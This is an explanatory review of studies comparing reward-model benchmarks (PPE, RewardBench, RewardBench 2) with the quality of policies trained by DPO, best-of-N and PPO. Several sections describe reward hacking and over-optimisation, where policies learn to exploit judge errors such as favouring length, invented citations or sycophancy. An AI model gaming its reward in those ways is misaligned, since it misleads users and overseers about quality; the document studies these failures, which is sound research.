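The model trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 38 points above the base model, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. That is a large gain for 8,000 pairs, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times the size of the base model, scored only 50 points above it.

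Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The top four policies were clearly better than the base, and the one trained with ArmoRM probably was too. The other four finished 2 to 6 points below the base, with overlapping intervals, so training on their reward models' choices produced no improvement that voters could detect.

The policy trained with the OffsetBias reward model scored 1200, 22 points above the base. This shows that a reward model trained on specially made counterexamples can produce a better policy. It doesn't show that the counterexamples were the reason, because FsfairX, the same reward model without them, was not among the nine. The two Skywork reward models were also trained on the OffsetBias pairs, and their policies scored slightly below the base.

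### Which PPE scores predicted the outcome

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, and they report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. In the published tables, accuracy on all the human votes correlates at 0.71. Mean correctness over the five benchmarks correlates at about 0.65. Mathematics has the highest correlation of the five, at 0.75.

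How well a reward model ranked the 20 leading models predicted almost nothing about the model it trained. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on individual votes of any reward model tested, yet its ranking of the 20 models matched the voters' almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, so the wrong verdicts largely cancelled out. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark, that accuracy may be the right measure for a judge that ranks individual responses in training, and rank correlation for a judge that compares finished models.

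OffsetBias departs furthest from the trend between human-preference accuracy and Arena score. At its accuracy of 59.1%, the trend predicts an Arena score of about 1181, 19 points lower than its policy achieved. It agreed with voters slightly less often than a program that always picked the longer response, but it ranked second of the nine reward models on correctness. Some voters probably chose the longer response because it was longer, and human-preference accuracy counts disagreeing with them as an error. The metric may therefore underrate reward models that aren't swayed by length.

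A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category was nearly the best predictor of the trained model's Arena score. Frick and colleagues divided the votes into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs of similar responses. They standardised the accuracies within each category, then tried summaries ranging from each reward model's lowest accuracy to its highest. The correlation with Arena scores peaked at 0.80 for a summary near the low end, and the lowest accuracy alone gave 0.79.

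InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, was right on 62.6% of mathematics votes but only 59.0% of votes between similar responses, and the model it trained did worse than its overall accuracy of 61.0% would suggest. OffsetBias was about equally accurate in every category, so judging it by its weakest one lowers its score by only half a point.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That is a good reason to check the weakest category before a PPO run, but it fits this experiment less well, because the DPO policies trained on fixed samples and couldn't search for responses that their reward model overrated. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that is poor at one kind of comparison mislabels more of those pairs in the training data.

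### The negative correlation with RewardBench

Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between these top reward models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them. The two Skywork models are the clearest example, since both were near the top of the leaderboard but neither produced a policy better than the base model.

Chat Hard scores fit the outcomes better in one comparison. OffsetBias scored about 4 points higher than ArmoRM on Chat Hard, and its policy also had the higher Arena score. But the intervals around the two policies' Arena scores overlap, and two reward models are too few to establish a trend.

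The choice of reward models put RewardBench at a disadvantage. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked popular, high-scoring models from its leaderboard, because these would be the hardest to tell apart. This narrows the range of RewardBench scores, which weakens any correlation. If the correlation among all reward models is $\rho$, and the chosen ones have a spread of scores $u$ times as wide as the full group's, the expected correlation among the chosen ones is

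$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

Suppose RewardBench scores have a correlation of 0.8 with policy quality across all reward models, and the scores of the nine chosen models are spread a quarter as widely. The expected correlation among the chosen models falls to 0.32. If the true correlation were 0.32, about one in five samples of nine models would show a negative correlation.

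Frick and colleagues tested 13 reward models on PPE's human votes, and the nine they selected include the most accurate (66.6%) and the least accurate (56.6%). The experiment therefore compared PPE over its full range of scores with RewardBench over a small part of its range.

Errors in the RewardBench labels make small differences between top scores even less informative. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), a researcher's blog post, estimates that about 95% of the labels are correct. A reward model that scores above that may have been lucky on a few pairs, and the post warns that optimising further for the benchmark is likely to be counterproductive.

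PPE also resembled the outcome more closely than RewardBench did. Its human-preference part consists of Chatbot Arena votes, most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and Arena users judged the policies. One of RewardBench's four main sections tests safety, and few Arena voters are likely to reward a policy for refusing a request. So a negative correlation with Arena votes is weak evidence that RewardBench measures the wrong things, though it does show the leaderboard was a poor way to choose among its top models for training a policy that Arena users would prefer.

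### How far nine reward models can support the conclusion

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation for worst-category accuracy is 0.80, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. PPE scores are therefore probably related to policy quality in this setting, but the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The data also don't show that accuracy in the weakest category predicts policy quality better than overall accuracy does.

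The experiment is limited mainly by its small number of reward models. More votes would help little, because the nine Arena scores span 44 points and a margin of 10 points around each obscures only a small part of the differences. Each reward model also trained only one policy, so the intervals leave out any variation between training runs.

Much of the correlation depends on two related reward models. Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B had the highest human-preference accuracy of the nine and trained the two best policies. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28 for overall accuracy and from 0.79 to 0.48 for worst-category accuracy. Some of that drop occurs because removing the two highest scores narrows the range. But the Athene models come from one project, so they may share some advantage other than accuracy. Several PPE researchers also worked on that project.

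Frick and colleagues also report more than 70 correlations in their two main charts, counting each combination of metric and category. If 74 metrics were unrelated to policy quality and to one another, the chance that at least one would reach a correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models would be about 40%. The real risk of such a chance result is lower, because the metrics overlap heavily and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start. The risk is greater for worst-category accuracy, which was found by searching over ways of combining the categories.

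The experiment also did not train any policy on the verdicts of a prompted LLM judge. On the human votes, GPT-4o reached 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, both slightly ahead of Athene-RM-70B. But their scores depended on the prompt. Claude's correctness accuracy was 68% with the Arena-Hard prompt and 59% with the AlpacaEval prompt. It is unknown whether either judge would have trained a better policy than Athene-RM-70B.

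### Votes as a measure of quality

Arena scores reflect which responses visitors preferred, and visitors can be swayed by the same cues as a judge. The longer response won roughly 60% of the decided votes in PPE, similar to the rate in AlpacaFarm. But on the coding questions in the correctness part, the longer response was the incorrect one in 69% of pairs. A reward model that ignored length could therefore train a more accurate policy and still lose votes.

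InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward seem to fit this worry. InternLM2-7B was right on only 45.8% of the votes that the shorter response won and 44% of the coding pairs, both below chance, yet the policy trained with it came third. Nemotron's policy came last, although Nemotron did best when the shorter response won, at 62.7%, and had a higher hard accuracy on RM-Bench than OffsetBias or the smaller Skywork model, which are also among the nine.

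To separate style from the rest, Frick and colleagues calculated a second set of scores. Style control adds the difference in style between the two responses to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, $x$ describes a response's length and markdown, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour those features. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same style.

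All nine policies lost between 2 and 7 points. Athene-RM-70B's policy lost the most, and its lead over the base shrank from 38 points to 32. OffsetBias's lead shrank from 22 points to 20. The order of the first six policies stayed the same, and the last three tied at 1170. So length and formatting explain only a small part of the gains.

Nemotron's policy was 6 points behind the base before style control and 7 points behind after it, so a penalty for plain answers is probably not why it did badly. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on votes that the shorter response won has a correlation of −0.36 with the Arena scores and −0.37 with the style-controlled scores. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that resistance to length produced a better policy, even after adjusting for voters' taste in style.

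After the adjustment, PPE's human-preference accuracy became a slightly worse predictor, with its correlation falling from 0.71 to 0.66 in the published tables. Frick and colleagues saw no change for the correctness metrics and suggest that these may be more robust to style, which makes sense because automatic checks don't depend on how a response looks. However, a difference of 0.05 is far too small to be reliable with nine reward models.

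The adjustment controls for length and markdown, but not for a confident tone, flattery or invented detail. It can also remove too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins for the useful information it contains. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, found that the same kind of control changed the ranking on its public leaderboard, and describes the method as a first step. The nine policies may have been less affected because they all learned from responses by one base model and so probably wrote in similar styles.

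### What changes when the policy writes new responses

DPO gave the policies little chance to exploit a reward model's mistakes, because the reward models only chose among 16 samples from the base model. For example, the Skywork reward model's preference for programs with "# good" after every line would have had no effect if none of the samples contained such comments.

PPE includes a test that comes closer to this danger. It applies best-of-N selection to the 32 responses to each prompt, raising N from 1 to 32, and measures how often the reward model picks a correct response. With Claude 3 Haiku's responses, InternLM2-7B's picks were correct 56.5% of the time at their best, averaged over the five benchmarks, but only 46.2% of the time with all 32 responses. The figures for Athene-RM-70B were 63.3% and 60.5%. With more responses to choose from, InternLM2-7B more often gave a wrong one the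 highest score. The model trained with it still came third, and Frick and colleagues suggest that this kind of test may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. They list the use of DPO and a single base model as limitations of the experiment.

*R-Align* (2026) supports the caution about other training methods. It compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on PPE's human votes, RewardBench 2 and a third benchmark. Each judge supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning on the same Qwen3-8B policy. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. Similar PPE scores therefore don't guarantee similar policies when the policy writes its own training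 responses, though one pair of judges can't show how often this happens.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes in RLHF. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of the reward models overall, but a higher score did not always improve results on the Arena-Hard chat prompts. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-controlled results and kept response lengths fairly stable. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer responses. The DPO experiment mostly did not show this length effect, which appeared here when the policy could keep adjusting its responses to the reward model.

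A reward model that scores high on RewardBench can also produce a good policy. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* describes a 70-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench with 94.1%. Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, trained with this reward model by reinforcement learning, scored 85 on Arena Hard. This is the developer's own account of one success, and showing that the RewardBench score mattered would require a second policy trained the same way with a lower-scoring reward model.

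Other researchers have since made claims like PPE's for their own benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. It criticises earlier studies for measuring policies with generic LLM judges or unrelated question sets. PPE avoids that criticism by using human voters. However, Malik and colleagues found that their own benchmark and others agreed well with best-of-N results but not with PPO results.

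## RewardBench 2 scores compared with best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

The gap between best-of-N and PPO is clearest in Malik and colleagues' experiments on RewardBench 2, their successor to RewardBench. They compared its scores with best-of-N results for 113 reward models and PPO results for 17, both more than the nine in the Arena experiment.

### Six domains and one right answer in four

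RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Reject responses with factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the response that meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer a refusal or an answer, whichever suits the request |
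| Focus | 495 | Reject responses to a slightly different prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Score all the right answers alike and above the wrong ones |

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty common tests of language models, since overlap alone could have made RewardBench 2 scores predict a policy's results on those tests.

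In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model earns the point only if it scores the right response above all three, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 80% in one of these domains ranked the right response above 80% to 93% of the wrong ones, because each failed prompt involves one to three lost comparisons. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, which differ in size, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

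RewardBench 2's Focus subset follows LLMBar's method. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong responses cover the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their environmental effects, and the shift in American public opinion.

In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, a weak model wrote the right response and a stronger source wrote the wrong one, but in Focus the same eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, wrote both. A judge that looked only at polish should therefore score about 25% on Focus, which is chance, rather than far below chance as it would on LLMBar. A low Focus score mainly shows that a judge overlooks the change of subject, and is weaker evidence that polish swayed the judge.

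Ties uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every right answer $c$ beats every wrong answer $w$. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

$$\min_c r(c) - \max_w r(w) > \max_c r(c) - \min_c r(c)$$

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4 points, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5. It ranks both colours of the rainbow above brown, but it fails the second test because the gap between red and green (1 point) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.5). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green. Both right answers are equally good, so the difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant to the question. This makes Ties the part of RewardBench 2 closest to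 a perturbation test, although its answers are so short that they can't differ much in length or formatting.

### Why a small reward model beats Gemini on Focus

The table gives percentage scores for some of the leading reward models and LLM judges in 2025.

| Model | Kind | Average | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
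| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | LLM judge | 80.5 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 77.7 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.4 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 72.8 | 90.7 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 |

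Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these at judging mathematics but the worst on Focus, where it scored 18 points below a reward model with 8 billion parameters. General ability doesn't explain the order, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the newer Claude Opus 4. One LLM judge, LMUnit, however, scored 97.0% on Focus.

Wrong labels are an unlikely cause. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method for producing Focus responses, though they did not check every item. But the Skywork model disagreed with only about 8 of the 495 labels, and random labelling errors would have lowered its score too.

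Coarse ratings may account for part of the gap. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each LLM judge and reported the better result. One asked the judge to pick the best of the four responses, and the other asked it to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a two-way tie for first place earned half a point. A judge that never rated a wrong response above the right one, but tied the two on 39% of the prompts, would score 80.5%. But if that judge could pick the right response when shown all four, its higher score from the other prompt would have been reported instead.

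Training data is a better explanation. The Skywork data, which includes OffsetBias pairs, greatly raises Focus scores, and the general-purpose judges probably had much less training on such pairs, if any.

In 2026, Yue and colleagues tested judges on five RewardBench 2 domains, leaving out Ties. They asked judges to pick the best response, so tied ratings were not an issue. Their written guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average from 68.3% with a plain prompt to 86.8%, slightly above the Skywork model's 84.7%. On Focus, the guidance raised its score from 88.6% to 92.3%, still 6 points below the Skywork model. Part of the original gap may therefore come from prompts that leave out the benchmark's criteria, but guidance didn't fully replace the targeted training.

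Yue and colleagues also found a trade-off between domains without changing any weights. By their published relative changes, giving Qwen3-8B the guidance they had written for Focus lowered its Factuality accuracy from 52.2% to about 41%, and giving it the guidance for Factuality lowered its Focus score from 74.4% to about 69%. Telling a judge to look harder for one kind of fault can evidently make it worse at finding another. The reward models trained on the Skywork data had shown a similar trade-off.

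*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on longer texts, found that most of its top performers were reward models that output a score directly. Many powerful generative models reached only intermediate results, although generative models did better on the reasoning subset.

A high Focus score doesn't mean that a reward model ignores superficial cues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scores 90.7% on Focus, but length often misled it in Zhou and colleagues' tests. *One Bias After Another* (2026), whose tests include the Skywork model that leads on Focus, found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence remain in high-quality reward models.

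### Choosing among 16 responses

For the best-of-N study, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations, to generate 16 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. The researchers then measured the quality of the responses that each of the 113 reward models scored highest.

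Average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these evaluations. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger, because Malik and colleagues trained many of the models themselves from a few starting models and two datasets.

The correlation of 0.87 is partly a result of using a weak generator. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but more of the 16 responses from these were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The correlation therefore applies to selection from a policy with plenty of room for improvement, and it could be much weaker for a policy that already gets most answers right.

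Of the six domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the best-of-N results. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted performance on mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties had lower correlations. Malik and colleagues suggest that none of the seven evaluations directly requires the skills these two domains test, but argue that the skills may still be valuable.

Alternatively, these skills may matter little when a reward model selects from a policy's own responses. The policy writes all 16 responses to the user's actual prompt, so few are likely to address a different question. If so, adding more evaluations of the same sort would not raise the correlation for Focus. Testing this would require samples in which some responses go off topic, perhaps from a weaker policy or with long, complicated prompts.

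The lower correlation may also come from training data that improves Focus but weakens other skills. The table compares two reward models built from Tulu 8B SFT.

| Training data | Focus | Factuality | RewardBench 2 average | Best-of-16 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, one pass | 59.8 | 70.3 | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Skywork, two passes | 93.7 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

(One of the paper's tables has its column headings in the wrong order. The Focus and Factuality figures here follow the order that matches its other tables.)

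The reward model trained on the Skywork data scored 34 points higher on Focus and nearly 7 points higher on RewardBench 2 overall, but it chose worse responses. Its lower accuracy on Factuality is one possible reason.

### PPO with 17 reward models

For the PPO study, Malik and colleagues started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Their reference, a version trained with DPO on the preference data that also went into most of their reward models, averaged 60.3. They trained the starting model with each of 17 reward models and reported the best checkpoint from several runs with different settings.

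| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, trained on Tulu data, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

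In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores made no visible difference to the trained policy. The reward model with the lowest score, 49.8, produced a policy that averaged 60.2, while the one with the highest, 68.5, produced one that averaged 59.8. All nine policies scored within a point of the DPO reference.

The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues had made by training on preference data with the labels flipped. The worst scored 6.1%, far below chance, and PPO with it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Such a model is easy to detect, though, and including it greatly raises the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results. In the published figures, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at only 0.21 without that one. For best-of-16 on the same 16 reward models, the correlation is 0.87.

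Best-of-16 results would not have predicted the PPO results much better than RewardBench 2 scores did. The correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is about 0.18 when the worst reward model is left out. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and performed best in best-of-16 selection, but in PPO two of them improved the policy by less than 2 points and the third by 2.3.

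### The lineage effect

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama-based reward models to a mismatch in lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers gave them different further training, so a mismatch can occur even between models with the same base.

Malik and colleagues trained the reward models below in much the same way, on both datasets together, with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data.

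| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, first run | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, second run | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

Starting from the Llama model raised the benchmark score by more than 4 points but removed most of the improvement from PPO. Reducing $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not restore that improvement.

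Different training data had a smaller effect. The reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that averaged 57.0 and 58.5, about 2 to 3 points below the DPO reference. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, which these reward models had never trained on. But the two datasets also differ in responses, labels and size, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

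The study doesn't establish why lineage matters. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the outputs of the model they started from. This preference could explain both sets of results, though the study didn't test that. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a preference for Llama's style would have little effect on which one is selected. In PPO, the policy can move towards that style over many updates and increase its reward without getting better at the tasks.

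Another possible cause is the scale of the scores, which accuracy does not measure. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the PPO objective as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can differ considerably in how strongly they influence the policy. The milder penalty is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so it rules out only a modest difference in scale as the cause.

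The experiment also used only one starting policy. A stronger test would train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model. If the Tulu-based reward models then did worse, lineage would be the likely cause. If the Llama-based ones did badly again, the problem would be in those models themselves. A mismatch in lineage isn't always harmful, since InternLM2-7B-Reward, from a different model family, was used to train the third-best policy in the Arena experiment, though with DPO rather than PPO.

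### Accuracy as a necessary condition

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful reinforcement learning but doesn't guarantee it. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model and prompts rather than use the published model directly.

Only the three reward models trained on flipped labels provide evidence that accuracy is necessary, and one of them, which scored 41.4%, still improved the policy by 2.3 points. The minimum useful score in this set-up may be between 41% and 50%, but an ordinary weak reward model might behave differently from one trained on wrong labels. The evidence that accuracy is not sufficient is stronger because it includes reward models with the highest scores in the study.

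To see whether the problem was specific to RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and found the same pattern on all of them. The Llama-based reward model whose policy scored 54.5 got 88.9 on RewardBench, 70.1 on RM-Bench and 64.6 on PPE's correctness part. The Tulu-based one whose policy scored 60.2 got lower scores on all three: 77.0, 66.3 and 57.5. Without the worst reward model, every benchmark's correlation with PPO results is between about 0.1 and 0.4.

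Later studies with other policies also found weak relationships. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They ran each combination three times, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computing power than PPO. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured accuracy mainly on the training prompts, but report similar trends on RewardBench 2. Most of these tests used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality, so a policy that learned to score higher on ArmoRM would have counted as improved even if its responses were no better.

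For LLM judges that write out their reasons, *R-Align* reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and the average performance of policies trained with those judges. On one of these benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the judges' accuracies were between 73% and 76%, so a strong correlation would have been surprising. On the same benchmark, a score that also accounts for how sound the judge's reasons are had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance.

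Best-of-N and PPO can disagree even when the reward models share a lineage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models trained in different ways from the same starting point, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives did about equally well in best-of-N selection. During PPO, response quality, as measured by a larger reward model, soon fell with the two alternatives. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in its reward.

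### Style changes that capability tests would miss

The tasks in Malik and colleagues' PPO study mostly test capability. A typical mathematics evaluation checks only the final answer, so a policy that learned to write solutions twice as long, with headings and reassuring remarks, would get the same score if its answers stayed the same. Its score on a chat evaluation such as AlpacaEval 2 could change, but that score is only a small part of the average.

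The nine policies that finished between 59.5 and 60.7 could therefore differ considerably in length, formatting and tone. The PPO results show that an extra 19 points on RewardBench 2 brought no gain in capability, but they can't show whether reward models that resist superficial cues led to less padded responses. *Personalized RewardBench* criticizes this study, among others, for measuring policy quality indirectly. Reporting the best checkpoint may hide further differences, since a run that peaked early and then deteriorated can look as good as one that stayed stable.

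In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the smallest reward model led the policy to write longer responses, but the choice of reward model changed results on code benchmarks by less than 1%. The choice did affect capability on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the policy trained with the largest reward model scored about 3% higher than the one trained with the smallest. To tell whether the judge had also taught its policy to pad responses, a developer would have to measure their length and style directly, or have people compare them with style held constant.

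## Why an accurate judge can still train a poor model

A judge can score almost perfectly on a fixed test and still train a policy to write the kind of response it misjudges, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highest. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and that the judge always prefers a response with one but otherwise makes no mistakes. If a benchmark pairs the policy's responses at random, exactly one response has an invented citation in about 2% of pairs. That response is the worse one in half of those pairs, so the judge is wrong on about 1% of all pairs and scores about 99%.

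If 1% of responses contain an invented citation and the judge always prefers those responses, the chance that it picks one when choosing the best of $N$ is $1 - 0.99^N$. This is 15% for 16 responses, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256.

This illustration assumes that citations are unrelated to quality and appear independently across samples, at the same rate for every prompt. If 1% of prompts always produced citations and the rest never did, best-of-64 would return a response with citations 1% of the time, no more often than a single sample would. The illustration also assumes that the judge always prefers a response with citations, whereas a real judge might only give citations a small bonus that a better response could overcome.

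PPO can go further than selection because it changes what the policy writes. The policy that maximises the PPO objective multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a bonus of $b$ points for a cue multiplies the cue's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.2 points would raise the share of responses with invented citations from 1% to 7%, 0.5 points would raise it to 60%, and 1 point to 99.6%. Real runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, and PPO can only reinforce a cue that the policy sometimes produces.

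Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let $p$ be the share of responses with the cue before training and $p'$ the share at the optimum. Then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original policy's responses with the cue, and $m_0$ is the average over those without it. When $\beta$ is large, the sign depends on which group has the higher average reward. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high scores can outweigh everything else.

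Suppose that responses without the cue all score 0, while those with it score 3 one time in ten and −0.5 otherwise. The judge prefers the response without the cue in 90% of pairs, so it would look resistant on a benchmark. Training with $\beta = 10$ makes the cue slightly rarer, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of responses that contain it from 1% to 29%.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation continues. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human raters and labelled the data for smaller reward models, which then supplied the rewards. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, the curves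 were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

The same pattern occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, and found that a length correction did not fix the problem and might have made it worse. The pattern also occurs with LLM judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary LLM judges kept earning higher rewards from those judges while their scores from a stronger, gold-standard judge started to fall.

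### How well accuracy predicted the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled reward model accuracy directly by training ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimised a policy against the other reward model and measured its improvement on the true standard, as a share of the improvement from optimising the true standard itself.

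RewardBench accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO, accounting for about 57% and 41% of the variation. The most accurate reward model often failed to train the best policy. Under PPO, its policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52. A policy that always ranked first would score 1, and one that always ranked second would score 0.5.

These figures may flatter accuracy as a predictor. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse at everything, but doesn't specifically teach it to like length or formatting. If a judge's errors were pure noise, and both the noise and true quality followed normal distributions, true quality would rise in a fixed proportion to the judge's score. For a judge with accuracy $a$ on the policy's own responses, that proportion works out to

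$$\cos^2\left(\pi(1-a)\right)$$

About a tenth of the gain in score would be real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine tenths at 90%. Quality would never fall, so the declines that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. They mainly attribute the declines to errors the reward model makes on responses unlike its training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training examples, then keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy could differ widely in how much over-optimisation they caused.

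In this experiment, accuracy on Chat Hard predicted results on ordinary Chat prompts better than accuracy on Chat itself did. The rank correlations with best-of-N results were 0.68 for Chat Hard and 0.53 for Chat, and with PPO results they were 0.50 and 0.35. But Safety accuracy predicted the PPO results on Chat prompts even better, at 0.61, which suggests that all these accuracy scores partly reflected how many labels Wen and colleagues had flipped.

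They also tried several changes to the test set:

- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the published margins of error. With a fixed annotation budget, extra responses helped for best-of-N but not significantly for PPO.
- The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards better responses.
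- Sampling responses from the policy's own starting model brought no consistent improvement.
- Replacing the test prompts with paraphrases weakened the prediction for PPO but had less effect for best-of-N.

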